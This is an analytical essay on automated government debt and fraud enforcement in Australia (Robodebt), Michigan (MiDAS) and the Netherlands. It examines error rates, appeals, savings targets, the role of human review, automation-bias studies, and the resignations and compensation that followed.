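Before Robodebt, Australian compliance staff investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. After the full online rollout in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, according to the royal commission's overview, which a law blog reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, puts the rate from November 2016 at 10,000 to 20,000 a week.

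### Volumes before and after automation

| Period | Method in Australia | Cases | Average per week |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Until mid-2015 | Staff investigated the riskiest files | 20,000 a year | 385 |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | Staff averaged incomes by hand | About 100,000 in a year | 1,900 |
| From September 2016 | The online system sent letters and averaged incomes | Up to 20,000 a week | Up to 20,000 |

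The department first raised the rate about fivefold without its online system, because officers no longer asked employers for payroll records. The online system then raised the rate by up to another ten times.

The faster an agency processes cases, the more people it affects before its mistakes come to light. A person has to receive a letter, miss a deadline, get a debt and complain before anyone can notice a pattern. If that takes ten weeks, an agency handling 385 cases a week will have handled 3,850 by then, and one handling 20,000 a week will have handled 200,000. By 27 January 2017, about four months after Robodebt's full rollout, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people.

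Robodebt continued after newspapers began reporting its false debts, and speed does not explain why. The Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017, about eleven years' work at the old rate, and another 928,751 in the two later phases. Four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the newspaper reports began.

The Michigan figures are rougher. State auditors counted 60,324 fraud findings in the first 18 months of MiDAS, or about 3,350 a month. Charette reported that the number of people suspected of fraud rose to five times the earlier average. If findings rose as much, the old rate was about 670 a month. According to Government Technology, records show that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. At 3,350 a month, a year's delay meant about 40,000 more findings, though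 not all of them were false.

After staff took over the decisions, the numbers fell sharply. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency opened 4,506 investigations in 2018 (about 375 a month) and 7,782 in 2019 (about 650 a month) into claimants who might have hidden earnings or not been unemployed. An investigation did not necessarily lead to a fraud finding. Fraud penalties for 2018 totaled US$36,756, a fifth of what auditors found the agency had demanded from just 22 people through MiDAS. The numbers may have fallen partly because the agency was catching less real fraud.

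The Dutch tax administration worked far more slowly than Robodebt. It wrongly accused about 26,000 parents over some 14 years, or fewer than 2,000 a year, while Robodebt at full speed sent about 26,000 letters in nine days. The Dutch administration labelled between 3,000 and 4,400 people a year as having acted with intent or gross negligence. These yearly figures are averages from totals covering several years, so they don't show surges such as the mass stop of benefits in the Dadim case.

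### One faulty rule and many fallible officials

Two methods with the same average error rate can do different kinds of harm. Suppose an agency checks the same 1,000 honest claimants every year for five years and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of them each time. In one version, officials decide the cases and make mistakes at random. In the other, a rule wrongly accuses anyone with irregular earnings, and the same 100 claimants have irregular earnings every year.

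| | Officials who err at random | One faulty rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| False accusations each year | 100 | 100 |
| False accusations over five years | 500 | 500 |
| People accused at least once | About 410 | 100 |
| People accused in all five years | Almost certainly none | 100 |
| Accusations left each year after a second check by the same method | 10 | 100 |

If mistakes are random and a claimant has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused each year, the chance of a false accusation five years in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Under the rule, fewer claimants face a false accusation, but those who do face one every year.

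The last row matters most for designing safeguards. A second official who also errs in 10 per cent of cases, but independently of the first, will spot 90 of the 100 mistakes, while running the rule again would repeat all 100.

Robodebt could repeat an error against the same person. The department reviewed several past years, so a casual worker could get a false debt for each one. The people most at risk included those whose employers had not recorded when they worked. Employers had to report only a yearly total. About half the income records that the tax office sent the department in 2016 showed a full year's employment, which was wrong for anyone who had worked only part of the year. Other faults also recurred. The system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count one job twice when it failed to match the employer's name.

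When officials decide similar cases differently, the inconsistency is a warning that some of the decisions may be wrong. A claimant finds that a friend in the same position owes nothing, or a supervisor sees two similar files with different results. An automated rule produces the same result for similar people even when it is wrong, and this consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. The Ombudsman's 2017 report endorsed Robodebt's business rules, although the rules were at fault.

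The victims of a faulty rule are easier to predict, and to find afterwards, than the victims of scattered human mistakes. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that the scheme's simplicity made its harms foreseeable from the start. Once the Australian government had accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel hundreds of thousands of debts with one decision, whereas finding the random mistakes of hundreds of officials would have meant reopening every file. But that decision came almost five years after staff began applying the rule.

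### How few errors appeals can catch

If *a* is the share of wrongly accused people who appeal and *w* is the share of those appeals that succeed, the share of errors left standing is

1 − *aw*

If 5 per cent of wrongly accused people appeal and all of them win, 95 per cent of the errors stand. Only more appeals would reduce that share, because the success rate, *w*, is already at its maximum and a fairer tribunal cannot raise it.

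Michigan comes close to this example. The state's final review covered 62,784 fraud cases and left out 4,955 that had already gone through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. The agency also withdrew 8,500 cases in August 2015 before a judge could hear them, but even if all of those are counted, no more than a fifth of people tried to appeal. Open Minds reported that judges upheld fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals. At that rate, the completed appeals overturned about 4,600 findings. The state later reversed 43,928 more in its own review of the files, so appeals had caught fewer than one in ten of the findings that were eventually overturned.

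In Australia, appeals were an even weaker check on errors. Between July 2016 and March 2018, 450 people appealed a Robodebt to the first level of the tribunal, according to the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). Of the 416 cases decided by then, the tribunal set aside 141 debts, changed 10 and left 265 as they were. The department had raised more than 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016 alone. Even if all 450 appeals had concerned those debts, only about one in 300 would have reached the tribunal. Carney's estimate for the whole scheme is one in 2,000.

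Many more people got a debt changed by going back to the department than by going to the tribunal. By the end of March 2017, the department had cut 7,456 people's debts to zero and reduced those of another 12,524, according to the minister's answer to parliament, reported by HuffPost Australia. That was more than 130 times the number of debts the tribunal changed in a longer period, but these corrections still depended on people coming forward.

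The 1 − *aw* formula also shows why Dutch appeals failed for so long. The courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so *w* was close to zero for parents whose only objection was to the rule. Nearly all the demands would still have stood even if all these parents had appealed.

People often failed to appeal because letters had not reached them, which was also why the agency had wrongly accused them. A former recipient who had moved house missed the first letter, so the department averaged her income. She then missed the debt notice too. Some people first heard of a debt from a collection agency. The notice did not explain the sum, so those who received it could not tell whether it was wrong.

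The department assumed that people who did not dispute a debt agreed that they owed it. Crikey (2017) reported that a department manager, Marc Mowbray-d'Arbela, told senators that if people had started repaying a debt, "we accept it at face value". Asked whether the department had ever audited these debts, he said he would have to check.

The older Australian procedure caught errors before they became debts. In 2009–10, about 25.5 per cent of discrepancies went no further because the recipient or the employer showed that the payment had been correct. If the same share of the 20,000 letters sent each week under Robodebt had gone to people who owed nothing, 5,100 people a week would have been wrongly contacted. By comparison, there were 450 tribunal appeals in 21 months. The true share was probably higher, because staff using the older procedure had picked the files most likely to contain a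 debt. The royal commission, in a passage quoted by the Attorney-General's Department, said individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

### Savings forecasts, penalties and "business cases"

When an agency counts each demand as money recovered, a false debt adds to its reported recoveries just as a real one does, until somebody cancels the false debt. If 95 per cent of false debts are not cancelled, nearly all of the amount they added stays in the agency's figures.

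The Australian government budgeted for Robodebt's savings before the department had established any debts. The 2015 package that included the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the new reviews. Ministers extended the scheme to further years in late 2015 and again in December 2016, when public complaints rose sharply. Savings from that second round of measures contributed significantly to the government's plan to balance the budget. Admitting the error would have left a budget shortfall, and the royal commission found that the focus on savings meant "it was never an option to stop". The private debt collectors worked on commission, so they earned more when they recovered more.

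| Robodebt, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$ million |
|---|---:|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Estimated savings achieved | 406 |
| Estimated cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net loss | 565 |

The scheme delivered about 8.5 per cent of the amount forecast in the budget. The government refunded much of the money because the debts were unlawful, but the scheme was already falling short because officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. They had also expected recipients to do almost everything online, and when this didn't happen, the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer the phones. The public service union called the scheme a "false economy" because employees had to leave other work to deal with disputes over wrong debts.

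The money also came in slowly. By early 2017 the department had collected A$24 million of the A$300 million it had demanded, according to SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*. The department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, explained that some people were repaying as little as A$5 a fortnight. At that rate, the average debt at the time, about A$2,250, would take more than 17 years to pay off.

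Michigan's penalties, which Government Technology described as the highest in the country, gave the state a financial incentive to allege fraud. For an overpayment of US$500 or more, the state could claim the overpaid amount if the claimant had made an honest mistake and five times that amount if it found fraud, before interest. On paper, alleging fraud therefore brought in more money unless later reviews cancelled more than four in five of the findings and the debts behind them. Completed appeals had overturned about 7 per cent. Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS, but this is not evidence that anyone wanted false findings.

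It is less clear how much money the penalties brought in. The US$20.8 million that the Michigan Talent Investment Agency was refunding in August 2017 comes to only about US$470 for each reversed case. The average is low partly because many people still owed the benefit itself and got back only the penalty and interest, but the agency had probably also collected little of what it had billed.

Dutch agencies used "business cases", in which the money they expected to recover paid for the extra enforcement. The House of Representatives traced the practice to budget cuts that the cabinet had left the agencies to carry out. Under its own business case, the benefits department had to recover €25 million a year, and the all-or-nothing rule made this target far easier to reach. In the earlier example of a parent who paid €100 too little, the rule produced a demand for €12,000, and about 2,080 such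 demands would cover the €25 million. Under a proportional rule, the same parent would have owed €92.31, and the department would have needed about 271,000 such demands. Money cannot have been the original reason for the rule, which dates from 2009, but it gave the department a reason to keep it.

### Whether scale explains the Dutch harm

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed money from about 17 times as many people as the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused. The average Robodebt demand was roughly A$4,070, whereas many Dutch parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Scale explains why so many people were harmed in Australia, but not why the slow-moving Dutch scheme ruined families.

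The Dutch case also shows that people can repeat the same error without a computer. Officials who read the files by hand all used the same strict reading of the law, so a second official was likely to reach the same wrong result as the first, and until 2019 a judge was too. Their errors were like those of the faulty rule in the table, not those of officials who err at random. The slow pace did not help the department correct itself either. Some parents waited two years for an answer to an objection, and the rule lasted a decade.

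By treating all of a childcare agency's customers as suspects, managers could stop hundreds of payments without establishing the facts about any one family. They could not have acted against so many people at once if they had been required to establish those facts first.

In Australia, too, the volume of reviews depended on the legal fault. The department could plan more than nine times as many reviews as its staff could manage by hand only because it intended to do without the evidence the law required.

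## Whether human review would have prevented the harm

The royal commission concluded that Robodebt's automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes this conclusion and a lawyer who took the commission's key message to be that there should have been "a human in the loop". John Philo, who runs a legal centre in Detroit, thought Michigan should have had people vet fraud findings more than a year before it did, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

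Human review means that a person with the authority and information to change the outcome examines an individual case. Staff took part in all three schemes, but they often lacked the authority, the information or both.

### What Michigan's two reversal rates show

The best evidence for human review comes from Michigan. When the state reviewed its fraud findings, it reversed 85 per cent of those the computer had made alone but only 44 per cent of those the computer had referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. On these figures alone, investigators appear to have roughly halved the error rate.

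Their effect could have been much larger. A reversal rate covers only people the agency accused, so it leaves out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose MiDAS flags 100 people, of whom 15 committed fraud. If the agency accuses everyone, 85 per cent of its findings are wrong. Investigators would have to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people, and none of the 15 who committed fraud, to bring that down to 44 per cent.

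| | Computer accuses everyone | Investigators clear 73 people first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accused, committed fraud | 15 | 15 |
| Accused, did not commit fraud | 85 | 12 |
| Share of findings that are wrong | 85% | 44% |

On these assumptions, investigators would have prevented 86 per cent of the false accusations, but the same two rates could have arisen if they had prevented none. The agency did not assign cases at random. If it sent investigators the cases with the strongest signs of fraud, their findings would have held up better even if they had approved every one. Many of MiDAS's findings were based only on an unanswered questionnaire, and if the computer made most of those alone, its findings were weaker from the start. The reviewers also worked for the agency and may have been more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a computer. Separating these explanations would require the number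 of flagged people the investigators cleared, which the agency's announcements do not include.

Even when investigators were involved, about 9,900 of the 22,589 findings were overturned. Most of these errors probably came from a rule the investigators were applying, which averaged wages over a quarter. In the interim results for partly staffed cases, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published in May 2017, about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals concerned wages averaged this way. Excluding those, the state reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500 findings, or 20 per cent. Investigators seem to have done much better when they used their own judgement than when they applied the averaging rule.

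Appeal hearings give a better idea of what a person with the whole file could notice. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he had quit his job, and it denied him benefits because of this, but MiDAS still accused him of fraud. At a hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud. Nathan Gazza had faxed his form to the agency, which scanned it into a separate system that MiDAS could not read. Gregory Saltzman forgot or neglected to register for work, a condition for receiving benefits, and the agency paid him for months before accusing him of fraud. The judge called its evidence "laughable", since failing to register could not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits.

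These mistakes took no special skill to spot. However, Kester, Gazza and Saltzman all won their appeals, so their cases may have been unusually clear. Staff also made plenty of mistakes. In the year to September 2016, after the automatic findings had ended, judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions of all kinds. This was partly because hearings often brought out facts the agency had not had, as the Talent Investment Agency pointed out.

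### When officials made the same mistake by hand

Robodebt began with officers averaging people's income by hand. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* counts this "Manual Compliance Intervention program" as part of the scheme. During its first year, officers raised the same kind of unlawful debt that the computer raised later.

People had also handled the cases under the older procedure. The difference was that the department no longer required them to get payroll records from employers.

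Staff who reviewed disputed debts were badly equipped to correct them. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the royal commission that the debt team used to send an explanation of each debt but stopped doing so under Robodebt. He said the way the debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical". Nobody had trained staff to review decisions based on averaging, according to The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

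Changes in early 2017 put a person back into the process before the system averaged anyone's income. For about six months the department also stopped averaging the income of people who had received a first letter but not completed a review, according to the Attorney-General's Department. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 76 per cent of the people it had put through the online system, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. From 2017–18 onwards, it used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. The first figure is a share of people and the later ones are shares of debts, but together they suggest that phone calls and reminders helped some recipients supply their real earnings. They did not help the rest, and most of the reviews the Australian Government counted came after these changes.

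The Dutch case is the clearest evidence against the common lesson that human review would have prevented the harm. An official examined every application that the risk model selected, and managers ordered benefits stopped en masse in the Dadim case. The file of the parent who had paid €900 of her €1,000 share contained no factual error, so a more careful official would have confirmed the €100 shortfall and demanded the same €12,000.

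### Experiments on algorithmic advice

Officials may also leave a computer's mistake uncorrected because they trust the computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. People given an automated answer check less, and may follow it even when other evidence contradicts it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The last two experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

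| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made them more alert to discrimination. Officials in 2014 might therefore have behaved differently.

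The experiments found no automation bias, but this is weak evidence that human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so a participant who accepted every wrong prediction from both would have shown no bias. Unlike the participants, the Dutch benefits officials did not see the model's score, although they may have known that a file was high-risk.

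Other research has found that people oversee algorithms poorly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews much of it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

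Other evidence suggests that human review can catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a predictive model to help decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the model's errors.

All these studies concern scores, matches and predictions, and they predate the wide use of language models. A language model can support its recommendation with a fluent written argument. Green's review gives some reason to expect that such arguments would make checking harder, because in several experiments people who saw an explanation trusted an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

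Experiments also leave out the pressures of a real office, such as a savings target or a manager who dislikes bad news. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on these organisational problems as well as the psychological ones.

### Green's argument about false assurance

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment. He found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, and some insist that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

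He argues that none of these reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Officials with discretion often overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. Meaningful oversight is also unreliable, because explanations can increase misplaced trust in the algorithm, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check.

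He also concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm. If lawmakers believe an official will catch the errors, they may allow an algorithm they would otherwise reject. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. The rules can also shift blame from the agency's leaders, who chose the system, to front-line staff with little power over it.

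Green, who does not want computers to decide alone, would make an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Carney similarly proposes public hearings on new benefit systems.

The benefit cases support his point about the word "solely". The Dutch risk model fell outside the strict European rules on automated decisions because staff took part, and HMRC's suspensions of child benefit probably would too. Michigan's 2016 law has the same weakness because it forbids only fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

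His empirical argument fits these cases less well. Most of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when making the decision. Robodebt and MiDAS decisions concerned past events. An official who doubted that a woman had earned A$1,000 in a certain fortnight could look at her payslip. Evidence that judges misjudge risk scores is little evidence about whether clerks can check payslips correctly, and the older Australian procedure suggests that they could.

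One could also reply that Green sets the standard too high. A reviewer who misses half the errors still prevents the harm from the other half, and Michigan's figures are consistent with reviewers catching well over half. Green could answer that this benefit disappears if the government would not have launched the system without the promise of review. That was not the case in Australia, where the department's plan depended on involving as few staff as possible.

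### Who deferred to whom

Deference means accepting the output of a system or an agency without checking it independently. Front-line staff, managers, oversight bodies and courts could all defer in this way, and a rule that a person must check each case addresses deference only among front-line staff.

| Who deferred | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Little. Some objected but had to follow instructions | Some, in partly staffed cases | Little towards the model. They applied the strict rule |
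| Managers | A great deal | Probably the most important | A great deal, towards the fraud team's suspicions |
| Oversight bodies | Decisive in 2017 | Little, but they acted late | Some |
| Courts and tribunals | Little | Little | Decisive until 2019 |

Many Australian front-line staff did not trust the system. One former Centrelink employee told the royal commission that colleagues at the service centre had noted "from day one" that averaging was illegal and unfair. Riotact (2023) reported that others described a culture of fear, and that many would not give their names. These staff were following instructions they disagreed with, so training them to be more sceptical of computers would have changed little.

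Their managers were more deferential. Elizabeth Bundy, the head of internal reviews, agreed at the royal commission that averaging could give inaccurate figures. But The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that some in the department believed officials could rely on tax data when they could not contact an employer. The tax data was usually a sound record of a year's pay, but the managers mistakenly accepted it as proof of what someone had earned in a fortnight. The scheme had in any case stopped staff from asking employers.

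The Ombudsman's deference mattered most in 2017, because his report gave ministers an apparently independent reason to continue. The tribunal, however, ruled against averaging several times. Australian law required the secretary of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy. Human Services corrected the individual debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, so independent review helped only the people who appealed.

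Michigan's managers had similar warnings. On 29 April 2014, the judge in Kester's case blamed a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and in July another judge wrote that the system had been unable to read the information gathered about a claimant. CSG, the state's contractor, reported in spring 2014 that documents for cases transferred from the old computer were often no longer available. The agency kept issuing automatic findings until August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester ruling. The judges did not defer to the computer, but they could rule only on the cases that came to them.

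In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court could have ended the all-or-nothing rule for everyone, but it upheld the rule for eight years. It was partly making a judgement about the law and partly deferring to the department, whose proposed reading it adopted. Parents would still have lost in court even if the officials who handled their files had been more independent.

### What a reviewer needs

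To catch a wrong accusation, a reviewer needs evidence that the system did not use. A Robodebt reviewer who averaged the same tax record by hand would have calculated the same debt. Economic Justice Australia, a group of legal centres, told a Senate committee that a data match should only be "a starting point" for an investigation by compliance officers. Michigan's reviewers would have needed the faxed forms and old files, some of which no longer existed. If an agency has lost the evidence, a useful review has to end without an accusation.

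Proper review also takes time and skill. Before 2015, Australian officers investigated about 385 cases a week. The department later sent 20,000 letters a week, and at the officers' pace it would have needed about 52 times as many staff to investigate that many cases. It could have reviewed cases properly only by shrinking the scheme and giving up most of the expected savings, and the smaller number of cases would itself have prevented much of the harm. Inexperienced staff are a poor substitute for experienced ones. HMRC dropped its check of wage records partly because it thought the check too complicated for temporary workers.

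A reviewer with good evidence still needs the authority to act on it. The Senate committee's report, as reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), describes evidence about a disability pensioner with an acquired brain injury whose case showed that staff could not override the automated process. In Australia, the officers who recorded job seekers' failures could decide whether an excuse was reasonable but not whether cancelling the benefit was appropriate. Until 2019, the department did not allow Dutch officials to reduce a demand in proportion to the shortfall.

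The authority to overturn a decision is of little use if using it counts against the reviewer. The Dutch benefits department had to recover enough money to pay for its extra checks, so each parent an official cleared made the target harder to reach. According to Baker, managers told Australian staff in 2015 that the new system would recover billions of dollars. An agency that wants honest reviews has to count a cancelled false debt as a success, or at least leave it out of the target.

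Reviewers also need a way to report that the rule itself is wrong. Otherwise they can only correct its results one person at a time, as the tribunal did. The royal commission recommended better channels for front-line staff to criticise new programmes before and after launch.

Finding a faulty rule takes far fewer reviews than protecting every individual. If a rule wrongly accuses a share *q* of the people it accuses, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one false accusation is

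1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of decisions are wrong, checking 30 random cases gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Michigan reversed 44 per cent of the findings in which staff had some part, and at that error rate ten cases would give a chance of more than 99 per cent. Reviewers would have to investigate each case fully, with payslips or payroll records, but an agency could do that for 30 people.

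In 2014, Human Services found that nearly all the averaged debts it tested differed from those staff had worked out by hand. The people who knew this result wanted the scheme to go ahead, and nobody else with the power to stop it knew the result.

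## Resignations, repayment and accountability

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the first parliamentary inquiry reported. No Australian minister resigned over Robodebt, and in Michigan the most senior person to lose their job over MiDAS was the director of the unemployment agency.

### How the affair reached the Dutch cabinet

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the Dadim cases for years with little public attention. From 2018 two journalists, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, reported on what the benefits department had done and what its managers had known. In parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose own party was in the cabinet, kept demanding documents and answers.

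Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, was the first to resign, on 18 December 2019. In November, an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, had concluded that the department had shown "institutional bias" against the CAF 11 parents, and recommended compensation. Earlier in December, parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. Snel had already lost much of parliament's trust by giving it incomplete information.

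In 2020, after Snel had left, the tax administration admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The inquiry's report that December singled out Eric Wiebes, Snel's predecessor, who was now economic affairs minister. On the day it appeared, Helma Lodders, an MP from Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, said it was too early to talk about political consequences.

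### Why the cabinet resigned in January

Five days after the report, the cabinet promised at least €30,000 to every victim, but this did not settle who would take responsibility. On 12 January 2021, a group of parents filed a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers. Two days later, Lodewijk Asscher resigned as leader of the Labour Party and as its lead candidate for the coming election.

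Labour was in opposition by then, but Asscher had been the minister responsible for childcare policy from 2012 to 2017. His exit put Rutte in an awkward position because Rutte had been prime minister since 2010, for most of the time that the department applied the all-or-nothing rule, and Wiebes was still in his cabinet.

The cabinet was also vulnerable in parliament. Its four parties held exactly half of the 150 seats, and opposition parties were preparing a no-confidence motion for a debate the following week. If one coalition party had withdrawn its support, the cabinet would have fallen anyway. All four were about to campaign separately and had little reason to defend one another.

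The ministers also gave up little by resigning, because the election was only two months away. A Dutch cabinet that resigns stays on as a caretaker until a new one takes over, so Rutte and all his ministers except Wiebes, who left at once, kept running the country's response to Covid-19.

The coalition's four parties won 78 seats in the March 2021 election, up from 76 in 2017, and Rutte's party remained the largest. In April, Rutte narrowly survived a no-confidence vote after wrongly denying that he had discussed a possible post for Omtzigt during the coalition talks. In January 2022 he formed a new cabinet with the same four parties, and he remained prime minister until July 2024.

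### Australia's change of government and Michigan's change of director

The Australian government conceded Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, six months after winning an election, and did not have to face voters again until 2022. Its prime minister, Scott Morrison, had taken Robodebt to Cabinet. In June 2020 he apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm. His government did not set up an independent inquiry and refused to show a Senate committee its legal advice.

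The Labor Party promised a royal commission while in opposition, won the election of May 2022 and set up the commission that August. The promise was easy to keep, since the inquiry would examine its opponents' conduct. The new ministers also had no reason to protect the old legal advice, and the commission could make former ministers and officials testify. The Dutch inquiry had less political distance from the people it examined, since its chairman, Chris van Dam, came from one of the parties then in government.

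Michigan moved Sharon Moffet-Massey from the agency director's post to another job in state government in January 2017, soon after the agency had reversed nearly all the automatic fraud findings in its first review. The governor, Rick Snyder, served until his term ended two years later.

Carr describes further changes at the Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA), including the resignation of its director, Steve Gray, in 2020 "as the case against UIA strengthened". In October 2021 Governor Gretchen Whitmer replaced the acting director, Liza Estlund Olsen, with Julia Dale. These changes are weak evidence of accountability for MiDAS. Gray was the lawyer who had attacked MiDAS's "robo-fraud" in 2015, and he took over the agency years after the automatic findings had stopped. By 2020 the agency was also struggling with a surge in pandemic claims.

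### Whether resignations followed the harm

If the number of people affected had decided who resigned, the Australian government would have been the likeliest to fall.

| | People affected | Per 1,000 residents | Highest post lost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Australia | 433,000 from whom the government unlawfully claimed money | 17 | No minister |
| Michigan | 31,000 to 44,000 whose fraud findings the state reversed | 3 to 4 | Agency director |
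| Netherlands | About 26,000 wrongly accused parents | 1.5 | The whole cabinet |

The order is the reverse of what you would expect from the numbers. The severity of the harm fits better, because many Dutch parents faced far larger demands than most Robodebt recipients. But it does not explain Michigan, where fivefold debts pushed some people into bankruptcy and no elected politician resigned.

Political institutions explain more of the difference. A Dutch cabinet depends on several parties, any of which can bring it down. Morrison led a coalition with a majority in the lower house and good reason to stay together. Michigan's voters elect their governor directly for a fixed term, so the legislature cannot remove the governor with a vote of no confidence.

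Timing also mattered, since the Dutch report appeared three months before an election, while the Australian government admitted its error two and a half years before one.

### What Australia repaid

The Australian government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had unlawfully collected and cancelled about A$1 billion in unpaid debts.

The refunds did not include interest or compensation for distress. The class action sought both, and in 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. About 394,000 people had paid more than they owed, losing an average of nearly A$2,000, in some cases for years. The settlement averaged only roughly A$284 each before legal costs.

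Lawyers had little evidence in 2021 that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy thought the scheme was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered the 2014 legal advice and the efforts to conceal it, which gave the recipients a much stronger case. Their lawyers appealed against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

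Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which makes the average payment A$3,800, about 13 times the 2021 average. Each class representative receives between A$20,000 and A$25,000. The government is also paying up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and about A$60 million more, mainly to run the payment scheme. That brings the total to A$548.5 million.

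The 125,000 are little more than a quarter of the roughly 450,000 people the scheme affected. A compensation scheme that people have to join, like an appeals process, misses those who have moved, have not heard of it or want nothing more to do with the agency.

A lump sum could also have reduced the benefits of people who still received income support. In September 2026 the government announced a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, AAP News reported.

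SBS puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements (1,763 + 112 + 548.5 = A$2,423.5 million). If the figure was calculated this way, it includes the A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

Michigan refunded money the agency had seized, but some people had lost far more. Carr mentions foreclosed homes, repossessed vehicles, and people who could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Many spent their refunds on legal fees from clearing their names.

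Claimants sued over these losses in two cases against different defendants. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in Michigan's courts in 2015, arguing that it had violated the state constitution by taking their property without a fair process. Patti Jo Cahoo and four others went to federal court in 2017. States are generally immune from damages claims there, so the five sued individual officials and the contractors that had worked on MiDAS.

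The first of two questions before the Michigan Supreme Court in Bauserman was whether the claimants had sued in time, since anyone claiming against the state had to give notice within six months. In 2019 the court ruled that the six months began when the agency took someone's money, not when it issued the fraud finding. This allowed the case to proceed, because people often learned of a finding only when the agency seized their tax refund. The deadline still excluded people whose money the agency had taken more than six months before notice was given, which helps explain why the class was so small.

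The second question was whether the constitution allowed damages, because no statute provided for them. In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that it did. A court may award damages for a constitutional violation by the state unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought creating such a remedy was the legislature's job.

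The state agreed to pay US$20 million that October, and the Court of Claims approved the settlement in January 2024. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 people and paid them more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. The average payment was about US$6,700 before legal fees. At most about a tenth of the people whose fraud findings the state had reversed received a share.

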